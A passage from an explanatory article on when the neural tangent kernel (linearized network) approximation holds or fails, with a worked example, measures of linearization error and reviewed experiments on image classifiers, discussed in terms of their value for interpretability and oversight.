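# When the tangent-kernel approximation of a neural network fails, and what that means for interpretability and oversight

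## What it means to linearize a network, and how to measure the error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Small image classifiers have thousands or millions of weights, and large language models have billions or more. To set the weights, a training algorithm feeds examples to the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody designs the resulting function, and it is hard to work out what it does from the weights. This difficulty matters for interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and why, and for oversight, the work of checking how a model behaves before and while people rely on it.

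One way around the difficulty is to replace the network with a simpler model that behaves almost the same way. The usual choice is a model that is linear in the weights, built around their values at the start of training. Linear models are easy to solve, so if the approximation is good, we can learn a lot about the network from it. Researchers use it to explain the effects of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset), to work out which training examples caused an output, and to predict whether a dataset will make a model unsafe. These uses all depend on how close the approximation is. In some settings it is correct to four decimal places, and in others it misses nine tenths of what the network learned.

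### The linearized model and the tangent kernel

We write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, and assume for simplicity that the output is a single number. The gradient ∇f(x; w) is the list of partial derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as one weight changes.

Suppose the training data are inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weights by

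Δw = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w)) ∇f(xᵢ; w).

Every example pulls the weights along its own gradient, with a force proportional to its remaining error.

The linearized model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the output in the weights:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

Here w₀ is the expansion point, the weights around which the model is built. It can be the random initialization, the weights after pretraining, or any other checkpoint. The model is linear in w but generally not in x, as *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) stresses, because the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) can depend on the input in as complicated a way as the network does. A linearized image classifier can still draw very crooked boundaries between cats and dogs, but it cannot change its features. The entries of ∇f(x; w₀) are a fixed list of features of x, and training only chooses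 how much weight each one gets.

To see how a training step on one example affects another input, multiply the weight change by the gradient on that other input. To first order,

Δf(x) ≈ η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the function K as the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It is large when two inputs have similar gradients, so a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. When computed from a finite network at particular weights, it is called the empirical tangent kernel.

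If the steps become infinitely small, an idealization called gradient flow, the approximate equality becomes exact:

dfₜ(x)/dt = Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)).

This equation holds for a network of any width and doesn't assume that the network is simple. The difficulty is that the kernel changes with t. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) explains that the kernel is generally unwieldy because it is a sum over every parameter, changes as the parameters change, and depends on their random initialization.

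Now suppose the kernel does not change. Collect the errors on the training set into a vector r and the kernel values between training inputs into a matrix K₀. The equation becomes dr/dt = −K₀r, whose solution is r(t) = exp(−K₀t) r(0). Each eigenvector of K₀ is a pattern of errors across the training set, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. The network fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a reason why stopping early can help. If K₀ is invertible, the output on any input x at the end of training is

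f(x) = f₀(x) + K₀(x, X) K₀⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their targets. This is kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning. It predicts by taking a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Normally a statistician picks the kernel by hand, and here, as Halverson notes, the architecture dictates it.

This would be very useful for overseeing a model, because the final prediction splits into contributions from individual examples, and one can calculate the outcome of a training run before starting it. But the formula contains only quantities from before training, so changes in the hidden layers during training cannot affect the result. Halverson objects that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning", since a network with a frozen kernel learns no features.

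### When the kernel stays constant, and when it does not

The classic condition is width, the number of units in each hidden layer. Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks as the width of the hidden layers grows to infinity. They proved that the kernel at random initialization converges to a fixed kernel, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. It stays constant because, with very many units, each one has to change only slightly for their sum to move the output as much as the targets require. Such small changes leave the gradients, and therefore the kernel, almost unchanged.

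*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) studies a simpler case. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input crosses a threshold, and only the thresholds are trained. The kernel value for two inputs is then proportional to the number of hidden units active on both, so it can change only when a unit switches on or off. Over a fixed length of training, at most on the order of √m of the m units switch for any given training input. The number of switches may grow with width, but the fraction of units that switch shrinks like 1/√m, and so does the change in the kernel.

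Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) gave a convergence rate for the general case in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. For squared loss and a step size below a certain threshold, the largest difference during training between the outputs of the network and its linearized version shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in the kernel fell roughly like 1/n as width increased, faster than the bound required. In another experiment, a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer followed its linearized version closely on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

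That is solid evidence, but only for the regime Lee and colleagues studied. They used small step sizes. They also found that the error grows with the size of the dataset, so a network wide enough for 128 digits may be too narrow for a larger set. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the error could become much worse late in training. They acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearized regime.

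Width turns out not to be the underlying cause. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any differentiable model behaves linearly if one multiplies its output by a large enough constant α and arranges for the output to start at zero, for instance by subtracting the initial network's output. The scaled model needs only about 1/α as much movement in its weights to hit the same targets, and over such a short distance the gradients hardly change. They named this behaviour lazy training. For squared loss they also gave a criterion that one can calculate at the starting point:

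κ = (distance from the initial outputs to the targets) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)².

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1, but it can also be lazy when κ is large. The numerator combines how far the outputs must move to reach their targets with how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. The denominator measures how much the outputs change per unit of weight movement. Scaling the output by α divides κ by α, as long as the initial error stays bounded. The formula doesn't require the starting weights to be random, so a fine-tuning run that starts close to its targets can in principle have a small κ even in a network of ordinary width. Whether κ is small in a given run has to be measured.

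*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) shows that a very wide network does not have to be lazy. Whether it is depends on how the initial weights and step sizes scale with the width n. In the paper's example with one hidden layer, the gradient that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to the weight connecting that unit to the output. In the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, the output weights have size about 1/√n, so one training step shifts each hidden activation by about 1/√n, which vanishes as the width grows. In the mean-field scaling, the output weights are smaller, about 1/n, but the hidden weights effectively get a step size n times larger. The two factors cancel, so each hidden activation moves by an amount that does not shrink with width. The similarities between inputs, as the hidden layer represents them, therefore change during training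 even in an infinitely wide network.

Yang and Hu proved that, for a broad family of scalings and networks of any depth, every stable infinite-width limit in which the output changes falls into one of two classes. Either the last hidden layer's representation changes or a fixed kernel describes training, but not both. The proof assumes particular smooth nonlinearities and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

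| Scaling with width n | Step size | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-kernel scaling | constant | fixed kernel |
| Standard scaling, the default in common software | must shrink like 1/n to avoid blow-up | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field scaling, one hidden layer | grows like n | feature learning |
| Maximal-update scaling, which Yang and Hu proposed | constant | feature learning |

In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) draw the same contrast for two-layer networks and call the mean-field limit's smaller initialization "perhaps more realistic".

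The theorem applies in the limit, but real networks are finite. A finite network in the standard scaling can learn features, and image classifiers trained in the ordinary way leave the lazy regime within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Width is therefore a weak reason to linearize a network unless one also knows the scaling, the step size and the length of the training run.

Yang and Hu also showed that pretraining is useless in the fixed-kernel limit. Training a new final layer on the pretrained features gives the same result as training it on random features. They illustrated this with word embeddings, the vectors that a model learns to represent words. In the fixed-kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states. Pretraining does help real language models, so a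 linearization around random initialization cannot be the right description of them. Any linear account of fine-tuning has to expand around the pretrained weights, and the width theorems above do not by themselves justify that, because they assume random initial weights.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Training is approximately linear" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

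The weakest claim, local linearity, is that a single small training step changes the outputs almost exactly as the current tangent kernel predicts. This follows from calculus for any smooth network at any weights, even one that is learning features, because the error shrinks with the square of the step size while the change in outputs shrinks only in proportion to it. Chizat and colleagues make the same point about whole trajectories. The paths of a network and its linearized version always start out close together, and they call training "lazy" in the less expected case where the two remain close until training stops.

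The fixed-kernel claim, that the kernel at the starting point describes the entire run, is far stronger, and supporting it requires one of the special conditions above or a direct measurement. The path claim is between the two in strength. It is the claim that the changing kernel, combined with the errors at each moment and summed over the run, accounts for the final output. This is exact for any network under gradient flow, but using it requires the whole training trajectory, not just the starting point.

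Successful training, even with a smooth exponential loss curve, does not show that the tangent kernel stayed nearly constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a short proof that the training error falls exponentially as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number, even if the kernel rotates and grows during training. Showing that the kernel stays nearly constant takes a further argument, which Zhao sets out as a loop: a stable kernel makes the error decay quickly, fast decay keeps the weights close to their initial values, and weights that stay close keep the kernel stable. This argument works when the network's width or output scale is large.

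### Three measures of the error

The output gap, f(x; w) − f_lin(x; w), is the most direct measure of the error, where w is the network's weights after ordinary training and f_lin is the linearized model. Evaluating the linearized model at w is called post-hoc linearization, and it tests whether the first-order effect of the weight change accounts for the change in behaviour. If it does, one can attribute the new behaviour to individual weights or layers by adding their contributions, but when the gap is large, that sum leaves out interactions between weights that contributed substantially to the change.

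Another approach is to compare the kernel before and after training, treating each kernel matrix as a long list of numbers. The relative change ‖K − K₀‖/‖K₀‖, which Lee and colleagues plotted, is nonzero whenever the two kernels differ. Kernel alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores overall scale. This is reasonable for predictions about the end of training, but scale matters a great deal for a run of fixed length. Multiplying a fixed kernel by a constant makes training faster or slower but leaves the final prediction the same, because the constant cancels in the kernel regression formula.

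The performance gap is the difference in accuracy between a network trained normally and its linearized model trained separately. The two can end up with very different weights. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues measured 91.0% test accuracy for a widened residual network trained normally and 56.7% for the same architecture in the linearized regime. A widened VGG-11, an older convolutional design, reached 89.7% with normal training and 61.7% in the linearized regime. Both linearized networks did much worse than earlier linear methods, which reached 82% to 84% using fixed features instead of learning a representation.

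But part of that gap has little to do with features. The linearized networks reached only 55.0% and 61.0% accuracy on their own training data, which is odd for models with far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are so small that the corresponding errors barely shrink in any practical amount of time. They also cite a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. A performance gap therefore reflects both what the linear model could represent and how well it was optimized.

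The same distinction applies to the positive results. Lee and colleagues report close agreement between a network and a linearized model that followed its own training dynamics. They did not put the trained network's weights into the linear formula, so their comparison does not measure the output gap as defined here.

### A worked example with two inputs

The measures can disagree sharply, even for a network with three weights. Let f(x) = a(b·x), where x is a point in the plane, b = (b₁, b₂) is the vector of input weights, and a is the scalar output weight. The hidden activation is b·x. The training inputs are e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and the target is the input's first coordinate, which is 1 for e₁ and 0 for e₂. Training is gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors, starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0.

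The derivative of the output with respect to a is b·x, and with respect to b it is ax. The tangent kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (b·x)(b·x′) + a²(x·x′).

At the start b is zero, so the kernel is 0.01 on e₁ with itself, 0.01 on e₂ with itself and 0 between them.

The output on e₂ is already correct, so b₂ never moves. The other two weights follow da/dt = b₁(1 − ab₁) and db₁/dt = a(1 − ab₁), so a² − b₁² keeps its initial value of 0.01. Training stops when ab₁ = 1. Together, these two conditions give a ≈ 1.0025 and b₁ ≈ 0.9975, and the kernel at those weights is about 2.00 on e₁ and 1.005 on e₂.

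Because b was zero at the start, the output had no first-order dependence on a, so the linearized model is 0.1(b·x). With the trained weights, it predicts 0.1 × 0.9975, or about 0.10, on e₁, where the network outputs 1. The missing 0.90 is the product of the change in a and the change in b₁, which a first-order expansion drops.

Linearized training still succeeds completely. It leaves a at 0.1 and raises b₁ to 10, which gives an output of 0.1 × 10 = 1 on e₁ and 0 on e₂. The linearized model then computes the same function as the trained network on every input in the plane, so the performance gap is zero. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the linearized model describes this network perfectly, even though it gets b₁ wrong by a factor of ten and misses the change in a entirely.

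Starting instead from a = 10 puts the same network deep in the lazy regime.

| Quantity | Start at a = 0.1 | Start at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| κ, the laziness criterion | 100 | 0.01 |
| Kernel on e₁, before and after | 0.01, 2.00 | 100, 100.02 |
| Kernel on e₂, before and after | 0.01, 1.005 | 100, 100.01 |
| Relative change in the kernel | about 157 | about 0.00016 |
| Kernel alignment | about 0.95 | above 0.999 |
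| Trained network's output on e₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Post-hoc linearization on e₁ | about 0.10 | 0.99995 |
| Linearized training's output on e₁ | 1 | 1 |

In the left column, the kernel has grown more than a hundredfold and has also changed shape. At first it responded equally to the two inputs, but by the end it responded about twice as strongly to e₁, the input the target depends on. This is a small example of feature learning. Kernel alignment changes little, because the cosine of the angle between (1, 1) and (2, 1) is 0.95. Even a kernel that had dropped to zero on e₂ would still score 0.71. The output gap here is 90%, although an alignment of 0.95 suggests a nearly constant kernel.

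Whether the performance gap is zero also depends on how long the models train. Ordinary training comes within 1% of the target after about 5.3 units of time because the kernel grows during training. Linearized training keeps the kernel fixed at 0.01 and needs about 460 units. If both runs had stopped at 5.3, the linearized model would have output about 0.05 on e₁.

The same example shows how the three claims differ. The first training step is exactly linear because only b₁ changes, but the linearization of the whole run fails badly. If we weight the actual errors over the run by the initial kernel, the predicted final output on e₁ is 0.03. If we use the final kernel, it is 6. We get the correct value of 1 only if we weight the errors at each moment by the kernel at that moment.

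Linearity in the weights differs from two other kinds of linearity that come up in interpretability. One is first-order approximation in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally on a given input, with the weights held fixed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this kind in *Whose Effect Is It?* to study experiments that copy part of a language model's internal state from one input into another. They prove that, to first order in the change of state, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole. The other is the hypothesis that a network stores a concept such as sentiment as a direction in the space of activations, regardless of how its weights changed during training. None of these implies the others. In the worked example, the output is *a* times the hidden activation, so it is linear in that activation throughout training, but the linearization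 in the weights still misses 90% of the output on e₁.

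## Image classifiers trained from scratch

Chizat and colleagues found that a network linearized at its random initial weights classifies CIFAR-10 images far worse than the same network trained normally. Their comparison doesn't establish when during training the two diverge. One could train normally for a few epochs, linearize the network there, and treat the rest of the run as a linear problem with a known solution, but only if the kernel has stopped changing by then.

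Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested how useful the tangent kernel was at different stages of training. Their main network was ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They trained it normally up to some epoch, built the linearized model around the weights at that point, and then trained only the linearized model. They repeated this from many different epochs.

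### How fast the kernel changes

To compare the kernels at two sets of weights, Fort and colleagues subtracted the kernel alignment from one and called the result the kernel distance:

S(w, w′) = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Here K and K′ are the kernel matrices at w and w′, and ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Like kernel alignment, the distance does not depend on the overall scale of either matrix. The kernel velocity is the distance between the kernels at two moments 0.4 epochs apart, divided by 0.4.

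The kernel's velocity was highest at the start, fell steeply over the first two or three epochs, and then levelled off at a low value above zero. The usual recipe for ResNet20 cuts the step size late in training, which could slow the kernel by itself. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a constant step size and found the same pattern.

The slowdown is real, but the definition of velocity exaggerates it somewhat. Velocity is based on 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between successive kernels. For small θ, this is about θ²/2, so a kernel that turns steadily at a tenth of the speed has a hundredth of the velocity.

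Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, finished training each pair of copies on different random batches, and measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. Copies made at the very start ended up in separate regions with a barrier of high error between them, but the barrier had almost disappeared for copies made after two or three epochs. The random order of the examples therefore stops determining which region a network ends up in at about the time the kernel starts to change more slowly.

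### Linearizing after a few epochs

The kernel improves quickly during training. Linearized training with a kernel from epoch 3 or 4 gave at most a third of the error it gave with the initial kernel. With a kernel from somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, the linearized model matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

The comparison slightly favors the linearized models, because Fort and colleagues stopped each one at the epoch where its test error was lowest. Linearizing late is also an advantage, because the expansion includes the network's current output, f(x; w₀), so a model linearized at epoch 60 starts with the predictions the network had learned to make by then. The match therefore shows that a linear model can make the remaining improvement, but it would take a different experiment to show that the kernel alone accounts for the final accuracy.

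In theory, a network is guaranteed to match its linearized model only if it is very wide and trained with very small steps, and ordinary training of ResNet20 meets neither condition. To separate the effects of width and step size, Fort and colleagues also continued training the network from each epoch with a step size of 0.001, a hundredth of the normal one, until it converged. When the switch to small steps came after the first few epochs, the network and the linearized model agreed. Networks that switched earlier still ended with clearly lower error than linearized models that started from the same weights. At this width, then, the linearization misses something in early training even when the steps are tiny.

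That last result calls for caution for two reasons. The small-step networks needed up to 1,000 epochs, while the linearized models trained for 200. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) also point out, in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, that Fort and colleagues compared networks that use batch normalization, which rescales activations with statistics from each batch, with linearized models that lack it. Neither difference seems to explain the gap. Fort and colleagues found the same early advantage in a ResNet20 without batch normalization. In experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, networks and linearized models reached their best test accuracy after roughly the same number of epochs.

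Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion lowered the error for every starting epoch, but the expansion was still inaccurate when taken early in training and improved only after the network had trained for a while.

In an appendix experiment on a wider residual network, Fort and colleagues put the weights found by linearized training back into the actual network. The linearized model had improved with later expansion points, much as before, but the actual network's accuracy with those weights did not improve at all. So even an accurate linearized model can poorly predict how a particular change of weights will affect the network.

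### One phase or two?

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute the idea that a fast phase gives way to a slow one. They trained a convolutional network on 64,000 pictures of dogs and horses from a large synthetic dataset that resembles CIFAR-10. At many points during training, they extracted the kernel, used it to fit a model to the whole training set, and measured the test error. They then plotted this error against training time on log-log axes.

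For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the extracted kernel hardly improved, and the network performed much like a model with the initial kernel. After that, the kernel's error fell roughly linearly until the network's training error dropped below 5%, which took 32 epochs. There was no later slowdown.

Vyas and colleagues consider their measurements compatible with the earlier ones. A hypothetical example shows how they could be. Suppose the extracted kernel's test error is 30% after one epoch and then falls in proportion to t^(−0.3), where t is the number of epochs.

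| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 30.0 | 24.4 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Drop per epoch since the previous column (points) | – | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Every doubling of the training time multiplies the error on this curve by 0.81, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. On linear axes it falls steeply and then flattens, and most people would put a boundary around epoch 4, even though the formula doesn't change there.

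Ordinary axes show more clearly how much accuracy would be lost by linearizing at epoch 5 instead of epoch 50, but logarithmic axes are better for judging whether a different process takes over after the first few epochs. On logarithmic axes, the kernel's accuracy seems to give only weak support for two phases. This doesn't settle the question, because the straight stretch covers only about six doublings of training time, and many smooth curves look straight over such a range. The kernel's velocity is also a different quantity from its accuracy, and the error barrier between copies disappears however the time axis is drawn.

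Both groups agree that the kernel keeps changing long after the first few epochs, which is the most important point for using a linearized model.

### The kernel at the end of training

To test the kernel by itself, Vyas and colleagues left the term f(x; w₀) out of their model and kept only the part of the expansion that depends on the gradients. The model's output therefore starts at zero, and it has to learn the task again. They trained a network on n images, extracted the kernel at the point in training where the test error was lowest, and fitted the kernel model to the same n images. The kernel model's accuracy was very close to the network's for every n they tried. It was also close when they fitted the kernel model to n fresh images.

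In terms of accuracy, then, training these networks amounts to two steps: the kernel changes, and a linear model with the changed kernel fits the data. This is the best evidence that kernels can describe trained image classifiers, but it only covers error rates. Two models with the same error rate can misclassify different images, so explaining a particular output requires a kernel model whose outputs match the network's.

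A trained network's kernel also depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between 500 and about a million images and fitted each kernel to 500 images. The more images the original network had trained on, the better its kernel performed, with no sign of levelling off. A kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images therefore cannot substitute for networks trained on more.

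They quantified this by measuring how the test error falls as the training set size n grows. In many tasks the error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), so extra data help more when β is larger. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from these exponents and ignores the minimum error that their fitted curves also allow.

| Model, on dogs against horses | Exponent β | Tenfold more data multiplies the error by |
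|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 0.49 |
| Initial kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 0.61 |
| Initial kernel, actual network | 0.185 | 0.65 |
| Kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 0.79 |
| Kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 0.80 |

The kernels in the bottom two rows are far better than the initial ones when examples are few, but the network eventually overtakes them as examples are added. This is because much of their information about dogs and horses came from the first round of training, so additional examples add less.

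The network kept its advantage over the initial kernels under most changes. It did so at a quarter of the original width and at sixteen times the width, with exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, and when trained without momentum, without early stopping and without random batches. On a different task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the network's own initial kernel.

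With 4,000 training images, the error first fell as the network became wider, then rose at extreme widths towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Theorems on wide networks predict this for the scaling that Vyas and colleagues used. A network wide enough for the fixed-kernel description to hold may therefore be a worse classifier than a narrower one.

The step size mattered more. With steps a thousand times smaller than usual, the network's exponent dropped to 0.204, just below that of the infinite-width kernel. Much of the benefit on the image task therefore seems to require the large steps of ordinary training. On a synthetic task, where the steps could be made small enough that shrinking them further didn't change the result, the network still beat both kernels.

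### Which labels suit the initial kernel

A poor predictor of accuracy can still be a good predictor of difficulty. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images but changed the labels, so that they could compare many tasks on the same inputs. For labels y(x) equal to +1 or −1, they computed the label alignment, which measures how well a kernel suits a set of labels and should not be confused with the alignment between two kernels:

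A(y) = average of y(x) K(x, x′) y(x′) over pairs of inputs = ‖average of y(x) ∇f(x; w₀)‖².

The second form follows because the kernel is an inner product of gradients. It is calculated by multiplying each image's gradient by its label, averaging these products over the images and taking the squared length. The result is large when most of the products point in compatible directions, so that a single training step moves many outputs towards their labels.

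Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built their first family of tasks from the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each eigenfunction assigns a number to every image, and the sign of that number is the image's label. The label alignment of an eigenfunction, before taking signs, is exactly its eigenvalue, so the tasks should get steadily harder for the linearized model as the eigenvalue falls. They trained three networks on these tasks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers, the small convolutional network LeNet, and ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers. The tasks got harder for these networks in the same order. As the eigenvalue fell, the networks became less accurate, took more steps to fit the labels, and moved further from their initial weights.

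On these tasks the linearized models did better than the networks, often by a wide margin. The comparison is fairly artificial because the labels came from the linearized model's own kernel, but it refutes the claim that changing the kernel always helps. The result held with Adam, another common training algorithm. It was less uniform on images of handwritten digits, where the better-performing model for LeNet switched around the 500th eigenfunction.

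In the next task, the two classes lay on either side of a flat boundary in the space of images. The initial kernel again predicted which directions of the boundary the convolutional networks would learn easily, but this time the networks clearly outperformed their linearized models. The initial kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly in both cases, although the linearized model did better in the first and the network in the second. That ranking may be enough to tell which of several labelings will be hard to learn, but predicting accuracy still requires training the network.

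On the two-class version of CIFAR-10 (the first five classes against the other five), the networks' advantage appeared mostly with larger training sets. With few images, the networks could fit the data while staying close to their initial weights, where the linearization is most accurate.

### Why the kernel turns towards the labels

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tracked how the kernel changes during training. They measured how much of the label vector its 50 leading eigenvectors, the patterns a kernel model fits fastest, could reproduce. To do this, they projected the label vector onto those eigenvectors and divided the projection's length by the label vector's full length.

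| Network, on two-class CIFAR-10 | Share before training | Share after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

When a network was trained to predict one eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with it grew much more than its alignment with the others, whose relative order hardly changed. Training mostly increases the kernel's alignment with the labels in use, which is why networks fit their training data so much faster than linearized models do.

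But high alignment between the kernel and the training labels doesn't guarantee that a network has learned something that holds on new images, because the kernel aligns with those labels during training either way. In one experiment, ResNet18 learned labels from the 400th eigenfunction. A linear model with the trained network's kernel fitted the training data faster than one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about as low as the network's. A few epochs of ordinary training were enough to make the kernel worse, whereas Fort and colleagues found that a few epochs improved the kernel enormously.

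*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) attributes part of the kernel's turning to the size of the training steps. Gradient descent with step size η is unstable in any direction where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. During training, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it, a state known as the edge of stability. With squared loss, the largest curvature is nearly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue oscillates too.

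Most of their image experiments used about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They trained each network from the same initial weights to roughly the same loss, using different step sizes. Larger steps led to higher label alignment in the final kernel. They divided alignment by the size of the kernel so that growth alone would not count. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and for a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them with the attention mechanism that language models use.

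Most of the gain in alignment came while the curvature was falling. In the fully connected network, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step in those periods, compared with a change of between −0.0014 and +0.0003 per step while the curvature was rising.

To explain this, Jiang and colleagues analysed a linear network with two layers. After a short time its kernel on the training data has approximately the form

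K = c² XᵀX + v vᵀ,

where the columns of X are the training inputs, c is the size of the output layer, v lists the hidden activation on each input, and the outputs are cv. The worked example with three weights has the same kernel, with *a* in place of c and b·x in place of v. The first term depends only on the inputs. The second reflects the labels, because v points almost exactly along the label vector once the network fits the data reasonably well.

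The largest curvature is roughly proportional to c². When it passes 2/η, the errors start to oscillate more widely with each step along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Eventually the oscillations push c² down. While c² is falling and the curvature is still above 2/η, v keeps growing because of a term proportional to η², which disappears when the steps become infinitely small. The whole time the curvature is falling, the label term gains weight relative to the input term, and the kernel's leading eigenvectors turn towards the labels.

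The proof covers only linear networks and needs strong assumptions about the data. The experiments support the mechanism more broadly, and the timing is not the only evidence. Jiang and colleagues also used a modified gradient flow that penalizes sharp curvature and closely follows the smoothed path of gradient descent. When they removed the penalty partway through a run by switching to plain gradient flow, label alignment ended up lower. With random batches, the standard way of training, the cycles are not distinct enough to test the timing, but larger steps still produced higher alignment.

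This may partly explain why the networks of Vyas and colleagues lost most of their advantage at very small step sizes, but their experiment doesn't separate the edge of stability from other effects of the step size. The edge of stability can't be the only reason kernels change, because in the worked example the kernel turned towards the target under gradient flow, without any instability.

### A vision transformer whose kernel settles

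A more recent measurement suggests that the kernel stops changing early in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, tracked the kernel of a vision transformer over 800 epochs. Its distance from a reference kernel fell sharply within the first 50 epochs and stayed near zero. Pictures of the kernel matrix showed a clear pattern by epoch 139 and looked virtually identical from epoch 219 to the end.

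They computed the kernel on only 10 training inputs, which gives a symmetric matrix with 55 distinct entries. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used 12,000 images to measure how the kernel had become more aligned with the labels. Ten inputs can show a large change in the kernel's overall pattern, but they can hardly show a gradual improvement in how it separates thousands of images.

The run also differs from the others in its training task, because the transformer was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images rather than to assign class labels. Its step size shrank steadily after epoch 40, from 0.0001 towards 0.000001, which slows change in any kernel. According to a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, the network's kernel converges to the reference kernel, so the distance between them is expected to shrink eventually, and only the timing is informative. The quiet stretch from epoch 219 to epoch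 799 is also less than two doublings of training time on the logarithmic scale that Vyas and colleagues recommend.

Based on this measurement, a linearization around the weights from epoch 200 might describe the rest of this run. Zhang and colleagues did not train such a linearized model, so its accuracy is unknown. The result does not support a linearization around the initial weights, because the kernel changed a great deal before it settled.

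### Choosing the expansion point

For these classifiers, the kernel at random initialization supports claims about how tasks rank by difficulty, about roughly the first half epoch of training, and about networks that barely move from their initial weights because the training set is small or the network is extremely wide. Ranking tasks takes little compute, because the label alignment of a single task needs only one average over gradients. Computing the full kernel of ResNet18 on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, took Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues up to 32 hours on four GPUs.

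A kernel computed after some training is needed for claims about the finished classifier, including how accurate it is, how much it would gain from more data, and which images it treats as similar. A kernel computed after a few epochs performs much better than the initial one, and a kernel from the end of training reproduces the network's accuracy on the data that produced it. Neither kernel can be carried over to a run with much more data.

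An overseer could use the initial kernel to screen a dataset before training. A kernel from epoch 60 can't be used this way because it exists only after 60 epochs of training on that dataset, and by then the network has already learned much of what the overseer might have wanted to prevent. The later kernel can still help explain a network that has already been trained.

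## Small networks that learn modular addition

Researchers have worked out in detail how small networks solve modular addition (addition with wraparound), so they can check the kernel against a known answer. With an image classifier, they can measure that the kernel has become more aligned with the labels, but nobody has a list of the features it should contain.

### The task and its solution

The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 29, for example, 20 + 15 gives 6. There are only 29² = 841 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as a list of 29 entries, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 lies between 6 and 8.

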